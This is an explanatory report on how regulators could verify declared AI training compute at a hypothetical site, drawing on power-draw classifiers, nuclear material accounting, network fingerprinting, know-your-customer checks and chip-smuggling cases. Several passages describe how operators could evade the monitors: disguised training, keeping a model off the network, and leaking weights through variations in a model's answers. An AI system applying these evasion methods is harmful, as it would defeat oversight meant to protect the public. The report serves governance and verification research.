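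Even a small error can matter near a legal threshold. The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. A reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be an honest estimate for a run of 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The inspector would need to see those assumptions to tell whether Larkfield had made an ordinary error or had chosen each assumption to keep the total low.

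Agreement between the estimates does not rule out fraud, because the same company supplies the parameter count, token count, hours and utilisation, and could misstate them all consistently. Both estimates also cover only the declared model, so they could match while a second model trained on other chips. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing disclosures can't detect fraudulent reporting. To verify the training directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

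### Figures from outside the company

An inspector can still compare the company's account with figures from other sources. Energy bills are often the easiest to obtain. Suppose each of Larkfield's accelerators, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. Over 90 days, 20,000 of them would use about 60 gigawatt-hours. A bill for 66 gigawatt-hours could be explained by 2,000 unlisted accelerators or by inefficient cooling in a hot summer.

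Energy use is a better check on whether the chips were running than on how much they computed. Baker and colleagues explain that raising a chip's clock speed increases its operations proportionally but increases its power use even more. The type of calculation and the amount of data the chip moves also affect its energy use. Chips repeat some operations during training to avoid storing the results, and a developer does not count the repeats in its declared total. Meters on individual chips would exclude cooling and other equipment, but installing them could mean altering thousands of servers. A utility's bill leaves out power that a company generates for itself, as xAI does with its gas turbines.

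Bills from a compute provider are more useful, because the provider already counts accelerator-hours to charge for them. A customer that rented 6 million hours on chips like Larkfield's could have done about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training at 50 per cent utilisation. This is an upper limit, since the customer may have used some of the hours for inference or not at all. A customer may also rent from several providers, so one provider's bills may show only a small part of the work. Erben and colleagues add that these records are less useful when the developer and provider belong to the same company. Larkfield owns its chips, so there are no outside provider's bills to check. European regulators would also often need cooperation from abroad, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe.

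Regulators can check the declared number of accelerators against chip sales records. If suppliers' records showed that Larkfield had bought 24,000 and its registration listed 20,000, the unlisted 4,000 could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, which is more than the declared model used. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large sales, which would help regulators map who owns large clusters. But sales records do not show where the chips are now. Larkfield might have resold them, stored them or installed them at another site. It might also have bought second-hand chips that the manufacturer's records would not link to it.

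An inspector can also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a model that scores unusually well for its reported compute deserves a closer look. This is an easy way to check a model reported as well below a threshold, because the inspector needs no confidential information about how the company trained it.

A high score can also have an innocent explanation. Better data and algorithms let developers do more with less compute, and fine-tuning can greatly improve particular skills with little extra compute. Distillation can also raise a model's score, since the parent model's training compute does not count towards the new model's total. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any one of them, so an inspector should use a broad set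 of tests. The method is most useful for finding a declared run whose compute was understated. It can't reveal a hidden model unless the inspector can test that model.

The four checks are most useful together. If estimates from the energy bill and the sales records both come to about 22,000 accelerators, Larkfield will have trouble explaining why it registered 20,000. The inspector would then know that the site had more capacity than it declared, but not what the extra chips were doing.

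### How nuclear inspectors treat a remainder

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with accounts that don't balance exactly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, calls the discrepancy material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount at the start of the accounting period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount measured at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 520 kilograms left. If it measures only 518, its MUF is 2 kilograms.

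How to interpret those 2 kilograms depends on the plant. If it handles only sealed, countable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. If it processes powders or liquids, some discrepancy is normal, because measurements are imperfect and processing affects the amounts. The agency therefore compares MUF with its standard deviation, the typical size of the combined measurement error. A MUF of 2 kilograms would be unremarkable if the standard deviation were 1.5 kilograms, but it would need an explanation if the standard deviation were 0.3 kilograms.

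The agency expects nuclear accounts to have a typical error of 0.2 per cent at uranium enrichment plants, 1 per cent at plutonium reprocessing plants and 25 per cent at separate waste stores. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* points out that a shift in the average is hard to detect when it is small compared with the standard deviation.

At Larkfield, the chips are countable items. An inspector who finds 20,100 where the register lists 20,000 should ask about all 100. The use of those chips is more like a powder, because the inspector has to estimate the hours behind each declared workload. Suppose the typical error is 1 per cent for the site's total hours, 20 per cent for the hours spent on the declared training run and 10 per cent for the hours spent on inference. If these errors are independent, the combined error in millions of accelerator-hours is:

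√(0.43² + 1.11² + 3.76²) ≈ 3.9

An inspector who investigated only remainders of more than twice this amount, or about 7.9 million hours, would wrongly flag about 2 per cent of honest sites. At 40 per cent utilisation, 7.9 million hours is enough for a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. A hidden run as large as the declared one would need only 5.6 million hours, so the inspector would flag it only a little over a quarter of the time. To flag it 95 per cent of the time without more false alarms, the inspector would need to estimate the inference hours to within about 2.5 per cent.

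Nuclear inspectors can reweigh the remaining material, but an accelerator-hour leaves nothing to measure afterwards, so an inspector checking AI training has to rely on records made at the time. The IAEA also compares the amount one site reports shipping with the amount another measured on arrival. Where Larkfield rents chips to others, an inspector could similarly compare Larkfield's bills with its customers' own records.

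Repeating the account can also help. The agency adds up MUF over several periods because random errors partly cancel while steady losses accumulate. If Larkfield hid a run of the same size in each of four 90-day periods, the chance of flagging the combined remainder would rise from just over a quarter to about 80 per cent, as long as the errors were independent. But if the inspector misjudges the efficiency of Larkfield's inference in the same way each time, those errors will add up too, and a year of accounts will be no more reliable than a single account.

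## Telling training from other work on a registered cluster

Larkfield says it spent the accelerator-hours left over from its declared training run on inference. An inspector can test that claim by taking physical measurements of the chips, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. Researchers have had good results with such measurements, but their tests on real hardware involved at most eight chips at a time, and Larkfield has 20,000.

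### Why training leaves a physical trace

During inference, the chips do a forward pass, running text or other input through the model's parameters to produce an output. Training starts the same way but adds a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, and an update, in which they make the changes. The backward pass is the main reason training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. An operator can spread the extra work over time but can't train the model without it.

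The update is short but distinctive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a chip's current dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip is mostly waiting for its memory.

A large training run also draws power in a regular cycle that repeats about once a second. Thousands of chips each process part of the data, wait for the slowest to finish, and exchange results before starting the next step. Their power use rises while they compute and falls while they communicate. According to published measurements that Kimpson and colleagues drew on, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Inference rarely has such a regular cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the servers keep regrouping them.

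The rhythm is easier to detect in a large cluster. If 20,000 chips rise and fall together, their combined swing is 20,000 times that of one chip. If they fluctuate independently, most of the fluctuations cancel out, and the combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 141 times that of one chip.

Total energy use is a weaker guide, as it was with Larkfield's electricity bill. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimated that in the worst case a power record alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure fell to about 6 per cent if the inspector could re-run the declared work under tight restrictions.

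### Where to take the measurement

The easiest place to look for signs of training is the chip itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre hardware. The runs included AI training and inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

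They then built a program, called a classifier, to separate training from other work. It correctly classified about 98.2 per cent of the runs it had not learned from, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. When they left one GPU model out of the learning data, the classifier was still more than 99 per cent accurate on ordinary work run on that model.

The readings reveal nothing about a model's parameters or training data, so a company has less reason to object to sharing them. But the operator's own software reports them and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say an inspector would need tamper-resistant readings from the chip, a signed channel to carry them and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. Kimpson and colleagues say such readings and trusted monitoring software do not yet exist. For now, a compute provider such as Larkfield could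 use the method to check its customers, who control only their own software, but an inspector could not rely on it to check Larkfield.

An inspector can get around this problem by bringing a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted recordings of models that were not in its training data into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55 per cent. Accuracy stayed above 92 per cent at every lower sampling rate they tried, down to one reading in 256, so the equipment need not be so fast.

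Larkfield would need 20,000 of these probes to cover every chip, and somebody would have to guard them. A random sample would be more practical. A training run that filled 13 per cent of the cluster for 90 days would occupy about 2,600 chips, and a sample of 30 chips would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if the operator can't move the run to chips without probes, and the operator could easily see which cables have probes clamped to them.

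A meter on the whole site's power supply avoids this problem because it covers every chip on the site. Kimpson and colleagues designed a method that looks for the one-second rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up and slows down. The 96 per cent detection rate reported earlier was for the most erratic rhythm they simulated. When the rhythm was steadier, the method detected every run.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. Larkfield's electricity bill and many ordinary meters would therefore be useless for this purpose.

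In the main simulations, one large job accounted for 90 per cent of the computing equipment's peak power. The method still found every run when that share fell to 20 per cent. But a run on 2,600 of Larkfield's chips would account for only about 13 per cent, so the inspector would probably need separate meters for different parts of the building.

Larkfield's declared training run would also set off the meter. If the run used the whole cluster at 40 per cent utilisation, it would finish in about 12 days, and the inspector could look for a training rhythm during the other 78 days. If Larkfield spread the run over 90 days on part of the cluster, the inspector would need to know which part. The registration doesn't give the run's dates or its location on the cluster, so the inspector would have to ask for both before installing a meter.

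### When an operator disguises the training

All three groups also tested operators who changed the way they trained to avoid detection.

| Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Probe on one chip's power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Site power meter (simulated) | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | As few as 27% of windows detected; 87% of runs detected within a day |

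The low figures for the two chip-level methods come from disguises that were not in the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises, tested them, and then added examples to the training data. After each round, the classifier caught all the disguises it had been trained on. The 43 to 87 per cent range comes from the last round, in which the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version. A regulator that used such a classifier should therefore keep it secret and update it often.

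Disguise was much less effective when training used several chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of this disguised training, because communication between the chips provided additional evidence. This is encouraging, since no developer could train a frontier model on one chip, but the largest machines in their study had only eight.

Gargiulo and Kulp improved their worst result by adding a rule to detect the dip in current during an update. The rule caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

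Disguising training also slows it or increases the compute it needs. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that worked best against the site meter needed 93 per cent more compute to train a model to the same standard. A related one needed 267 per cent more, and the meter still detected every run within six hours. Kimpson and colleagues measured both increases on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Larkfield's, so the increases could be quite different for a large model.

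If the 93 per cent figure did hold at Larkfield, hiding a run from the meter would make it easier to detect through compute accounting. A hidden run the size of the declared one would take about 10.7 million accelerator-hours instead of 5.6 million. The chance that the 90-day account flagged it would rise from a little over a quarter to about three-quarters, as long as Larkfield could not pass off the extra hours as declared work.

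In the simulations, 13 per cent of the runs with the most effective disguise still escaped the meter for a full day. Monitoring for longer would not have helped much, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up on average and the test would probably never have caught them.

### Comparing the work with the declaration

An inspector can record what the declared work looks like and check for anything different, without having to learn what training looks like. This suits a registration because the operator has already said what its chips should be doing. Kimpson (2026) tested the idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current probe on one H200. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text with a small language model.

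Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, although it had never had an example of training to learn from. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour when the chip is busy.

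An alarm means only that the work differed from what was declared. The monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly when the chip ran non-AI programs. At Larkfield, an alarm might come from a new model that engineers had forgotten to declare, so the inspector would have to investigate before calling the work training.

The method depends on a trustworthy recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left out a kind of declared work altogether, the monitor raised alarms whenever the chip did it, so the mistake was obvious. But if even a small amount of training gets into the recording, the monitor can accept later training as normal, with no sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording conditions so that the operator can't train during it. They should also spread the recording over several days, because a monitor based on a single session wrongly flagged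 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

Inspectors can test the monitor by arranging training runs for it to detect. These runs have to resemble the hidden training inspectors are worried about, because a faulty monitor may still recognise the most obvious training.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One missed a hidden training run completely. The other caught it but flagged all the declared prompt-reading as training. These results suggest that an inspector should test a classifier at each new site before using it there. They do not show that the original 97 per cent was wrong, because the two studies used different equipment settings and models.

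Recording the declared work avoids that problem but may be slow. Larkfield may serve dozens of models under constantly changing demand, and each kind of work would need its own recording. Kimpson did not test how the effort grows with the number of models.

### How false alarms add up

A 1 per cent false-alarm rate sounds low, but a site meter that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day:

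288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day

Over 90 days, an honest Larkfield would have about 260 false alarms. If the errors were independent, it would have at least one alarm on 94 per cent of days. A site that was training openly would have one on practically every day. An alarm on a single day therefore barely changes the odds of a violation.

The number of alarms is much more useful. An honest site would have ten or more alarms on fewer than one day in 1,000, again assuming independent errors, while undisguised training would set off nearly all 288 checks. Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible version. They turned each check into a measure of the evidence for training, multiplied these measures as the day went on, and raised an alarm once the product passed 1,000. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 0.1 per cent however long the inspector watches. The method raised three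 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per site matters when a regulator watches many sites. With 100 honest sites, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 per cent.

Chip-level monitors have a similar problem because there are so many chips. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3 per cent of inference at Larkfield as training, it would be flagging about 600 chips at any moment. Kimpson's monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate 20,000 monitors would raise about 2,300 an hour. Since training involves many chips working together, an inspector could ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of connected chips that trigger alarms at the same time.

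Combining checks removes random errors but not errors with a lasting cause. A harmless program that repeats once a second all day could set off all 288 checks, and the combined result would be a false detection with high confidence. Kimpson and colleagues tried the site-meter approach on five simulated non-training loads, including a repetitive non-AI program, a power controller that switched on and off, and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Their classifiers labelled each as training at least 97 per cent of the time. Bulk inference, such as running a long set of tests on a model, might also be mistaken for training.

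Before monitoring begins, the inspector could list the harmless rhythms in each site's power use. The list would need regular checks, since an operator might try to make its training resemble an item on it. A data centre may also install equipment that smooths its power use to protect the electricity grid, which could hide the rhythm of training. The inspector should therefore place the meter between that equipment and the chips.

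In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch does not itself show whether the cause was cheating or malfunction. The agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but it will deter nobody if operators can explain every alarm as a fault. Cankaya suggests that both sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of error or malice. For Larkfield, the first disclosure could be which job was running when the alarms occurred.

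### What network records can add

Power measurements can suggest that a chip is training but can't show which model it is working on. Network records can help identify the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, it would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.

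The inspector would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector would choose some fingerprints at random and ask for the corresponding data. A secure facility would check whether the declared work could have produced that data, without showing it to the inspector. The operator could not substitute more innocent-looking data, because its fingerprint would not match.

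A small sample can be enough to expose false records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of records were false, checking 3,200 records at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and the number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site has. An inspector at Larkfield could therefore check a busy service without reading all its customers' conversations.

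The device would record only data that enters or leaves, so if Larkfield trained a hidden model and kept it in the building, the device would have no direct record of the training. The inspector might not notice until Larkfield tried to send the model elsewhere or began serving customers answers that did not match the declared model's. Taps on the connections between chips could record the training as it happened, and Cankaya and colleagues say they will describe such taps in later work.

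The design also assumes that all data passes through the device. An employee could bypass it by carrying out a storage drive, so the site would need physical security as well. Even then, an operator might be able to hide data in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving customers and the operator controls all the answers. Making the answers exactly reproducible would remove most of the risk, because any variation would then stand out.

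Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A single data-centre connection can carry 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The power measurements are more developed. Researchers have already used the probes and on-chip readings on real chips. The site meter needs no new hardware, but its detection method has run only on simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements but had to devise their own model of inference power, which they have not checked against a real service. They plan a test with an external meter and several GPUs. An inspector could sensibly use probes and a site meter now to decide where to look more closely, but not as the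 sole basis for a penalty.

### Inference that serves training

All these methods can correctly identify inference without showing what it is for. Developers often use a model's outputs to train another model or improve the same one. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a maths problem, and the developer scores them and updates the model to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and the chips that do it may never run a backward pass or update the model.

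Suppose Larkfield used 16,000 accelerators to generate attempts and 4,000 to update the model. Power probes would correctly show that four-fifths of the cluster was running inference, and a monitor that compared those chips with recordings of declared inference might raise no alarm. But the model would have nothing to learn from without the attempts, so all 20,000 accelerators would be contributing to the training.

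New York and the European Commission may both count some of this work towards a model's training compute. An operator that described all its inference as a service to customers could therefore hide part of a training run without misreporting what any chip was doing.

Detection rates from ordinary training may not apply to reinforcement learning either. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings were all of fine-tuning, with at least one update every five seconds. A reinforcement-learning run may generate attempts for much longer between updates, so its rhythm could be slower than the one the site meter is designed to detect. Cankaya asks how much hidden inference and reinforcement learning would matter under an international agreement, but leaves the question open.

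An inspector could start by comparing the amount of text the chips generated with the amount that left the building. In the earlier example, Larkfield's logs showed 68 trillion tokens of inference. If network records showed only 40 trillion going to customers, the other 28 trillion would have stayed inside. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, generating them would have taken 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 70 per cent of the compute in the declared training run.

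There could be an innocent explanation, since many models write out long reasoning that customers never receive, and staff may use the models for their own work. Larkfield should be able to show how much text went to each use. If it has saved millions of scored attempts, the inspector should ask which model it trained on them.

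## Finding who really uses the registered computing power

Power readings can show that Larkfield's chips are training a model, but not who ordered the training or who will keep the result. Suppose Larkfield rents 2,000 accelerators to each of three small companies for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, each company could train with about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. If one person controls all three companies and they are training a single model, the total is about 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the threshold. Larkfield's chip counts, bills and contracts could be accurate in either case.

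Larkfield itself may not know about the connection. Whether an inspector can find it depends on what Larkfield asked its customers and whether the inspector can compare their answers with those the same people gave elsewhere.

### Identifying the customer

"Know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are. Compute providers already hold much of the information that a similar rule would need. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, access times and device identifiers.

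These details identify whoever opened the account, who may be acting for somebody else. The provider also needs to know the customer's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. A list of large shareholders is a good start, but someone can also control a company through a loan, a contract or a relative's shares.

The source of the money can be more revealing. Each of Larkfield's three customers is renting 4.3 million accelerator-hours, which would cost $8.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A company with no products, few staff and no investors should have trouble explaining where it got that money. If a different company pays the bill, Larkfield should ask why.

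Larkfield should also ask what each customer intends to do with the chips and who will receive any model it trains. It can compare the stated use with the order and with the kind of work the chips later do. The named recipient is harder to check, but the inspector will have a statement to hold the customer to.

Accounts may be controlled by the same user if they share an owner, a payer or a device, or if one account continues training a model that another began. A shared device is stronger evidence than a shared owner or payer. Many unrelated start-ups have the same investor, and a reseller may pay for hundreds of separate customers, but independent companies have much less reason to log in from the same laptop.

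### How banks treat split payments

Seferis and Fist compare compute structuring to splitting up large payments to avoid bank reporting rules. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $27,000 could make three deposits of $9,000, each lawful on its own, and the government would never receive the report that might have led it to investigate the money.

Congress therefore made it an offence to split transactions to avoid the report. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the money came from a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had used cash to buy cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks to pay a casino debt. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the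 person meant to avoid the report, so a restaurant that deposits $9,000 every night because that is what it earned commits no offence.

A bank must also treat several cash deposits as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and together exceed $10,000 in one business day. This includes deposits made by friends the person sends. Banks must separately report suspicious patterns, which can extend over a longer period.

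An AI law could copy both parts by banning the splitting of training to avoid a report and requiring providers to add up related jobs. This would be harder than adding up cash deposits is for banks, because the training runs may be for unrelated models, which compute thresholds count separately. A high total across related accounts would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but not proof of a violation. Providers would also have to add up jobs over months, since a large training run takes far longer than a day.

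### Seferis and Fist's method

Seferis and Fist propose a way for providers to automate this adding up. The provider first sorts each customer's jobs using three measurements: the total compute, the number of operations per second, and the speed at which servers exchange data. If all three exceed set limits, the provider labels the job "training". If only one or two do, the provider labels it "potentially training". The provider also accepts a customer's own statement that a job is training.

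The limit on total compute for a single job has to be well below the legal threshold, or the method would miss the parts of a training run split into smaller jobs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The provider then looks at all the jobs that one customer ran in a given period and might have used for training. It adds together jobs that ran one after another, as well as jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, the provider flags the customer for inspection.

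The speed limit catches a customer who has not yet used much compute but is on course to do so. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they would set the limit so that a run slow enough to escape it would take at least three or four years. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a minimum of three years, or 94.6 million seconds, the limit would be:

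10^26 ÷ 94,600,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second

About 2,600 of Larkfield's accelerators reach that speed at 40 per cent utilisation. None of the three companies would exceed the limit with its 2,000 accelerators, but their combined 6,000 would. The method examines one customer at a time, so Larkfield would notice this only if it knew that the companies belong together. A false identity can therefore defeat the method even if every measurement is correct.

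The method rests on four other assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can support the training of the most advanced models.
- Providers can record the three measurements without reading customers' code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share records of large jobs, either with each other or with a regulator.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers so far share records only to a limited extent. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

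They argue that customers can't easily disguise a large run, because any disguise adds activity and cannot remove the computation that training needs. This is convincing for total compute, but less so for the data exchanged between servers, which new training methods can greatly reduce. They also reasoned about possible cases rather than testing the method on real customer records, so nobody knows how often it would flag honest customers.

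That could happen often, since exceeding one limit is enough to make a job "potentially training". A large chatbot service or a weather simulation might qualify. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect that only a few companies will be able to afford frontier training, so unnecessary inspections would not cost much. With the European threshold, however, the same ratio would put the limit for a single job at 10^23 FLOP, or about 70,000 accelerator-hours on Larkfield's chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost $140,000, which many ordinary businesses could afford.

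Seferis and Fist consider a delay of three years or more "effectively safe", because other developers will have moved ahead and governments will have had time to react. That may be true if the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, but a model that can help someone build a weapon may still be dangerous three years later. Seferis and Fist also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the limits.

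Finally, the records come from the provider, so they can help an inspector check the three companies renting from Larkfield but are much less useful for checking Larkfield itself.

### Training across several sites

A single training run may use several data centres for ordinary business reasons. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 this way, and they expect electricity shortages to make it more common. They call this distributed training because one organisation coordinates it. In decentralised training, many contributors provide chips and nobody is in overall control.

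A register of sites may not show how large a training run is if the run is split between several sites, even when the company reports honestly. If Larkfield hosted a quarter of a run, its entry could be correct and still give a poor idea of the size of the model. A regulator could give each run a number and require every site to report its accelerator-hours under that number. This would solve the problem for honest companies, but a dishonest company would leave some sites out.

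Each site usually trains its own copy of the model on part of the data. Exchanging results after every step, as the chips in a single cluster do, requires extremely fast connections. Newer methods let the sites train separately for longer between exchanges, and Kryś and colleagues report that this often cuts communication by a factor of up to 500.

This weakens Seferis and Fist's assumptions. Smaller clusters become more useful for large runs, so a regulator may have to watch many more than ten providers. Each provider sees only part of the run, so sharing records becomes essential. And the method counts simultaneous jobs together only if they exchange a lot of data, which they no longer need to do.

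Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave noticeable traffic. They add that a training run normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so any regular exchange would look suspicious. They accept that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a frontier model almost independently and combine them at the end. At the time, the low-communication experiments they relied on had used four servers with eight accelerators each.

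By 2025, start-ups had gone further, training models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, although the models performed worse than others of similar size. The chips training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. If the sites training Larkfield's 100-billion-parameter model exchanged updates at the same interval, and each exchange were a full copy of the model at two bytes per parameter, each site would send about 680 terabytes in 90 days. A customer who claimed to be running a physics simulation would find that hard to explain. But the traffic would average only 0.7 gigabits a second, less than 1 per cent of what one fast data-centre connection can carry, so a provider would probably not notice it without measuring each customer's traffic separately.

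Kryś and colleagues think operators could also make the pattern of exchanges harder to recognise, and they say that customer checks and workload monitoring are not advancing fast enough to deal with the risk. But they note that the new methods don't reduce the computing a model needs, so somebody still has to buy or rent the accelerator-hours. As a run is spread out further, an inspector should rely more on records of who paid for chips and less on the traffic between them.

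### False users in chip exports

The closest enforcement record comes from US export controls. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced accelerators to China, so a seller has to know who will receive them. By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These cases show how people hide the real user behind an acceptable customer, although they concern where chips went rather than what anyone trained on them.

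One case has led to convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, bought Nvidia accelerators from a supplier in North Carolina. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that controlled products must stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He never obtained a licence. Prosecutors said shipping papers described the goods as items such as adapter cards and computer servers, and some of the chips went to Hong Kong through Singapore.

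Hao Global itself should have raised suspicion. Hsu founded the company in 2014, but it did no business until October 2024. It then bought or tried to buy chips worth $160.8 million while operating from an empty office suite with a fake address. More than $50 million of the money came from China, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. A seller that asked how an inactive company could afford such an order might have discovered the scheme from the payments alone. Commerce Department agents stopped one shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty that October. The US attorney called it the first conviction of its kind, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

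Prosecutors in the same investigation charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. They alleged that buyers acting for others obtained Nvidia chips by naming false customers, and that Gong's workers replaced the labels with those of a made-up company. An undercover agent watched them do this in a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Unlike Hsu, Gong had not been convicted when prosecutors announced the case.

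In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described a second, much larger case, an alleged plot to send American servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that false documents named it as the end user, while a logistics firm put many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China without an export licence.

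According to the indictment, the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies, where the company was supposedly storing the real ones. They used some of them for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and again for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. The department's announcement doesn't explain what first led investigators to the scheme.

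One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, while Ruei-Tsang Chang remains a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other two. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* (2026).

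The case is a warning about relying on private companies to check their customers. If the indictment is right, one of the manufacturer's senior executives helped deceive the company's own compliance team, which audited the buyer. A compute provider's sales staff could have a similar reason to protect a profitable customer.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the closest to Larkfield's, but no court has found that Megaspeed did anything wrong. American officials are examining whether it helped Chinese companies use advanced Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement with the Commerce Department about the investigation on 17 November. If Megaspeed did help them, the chips' real users would not have been the named buyer,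 even if the chips never moved.

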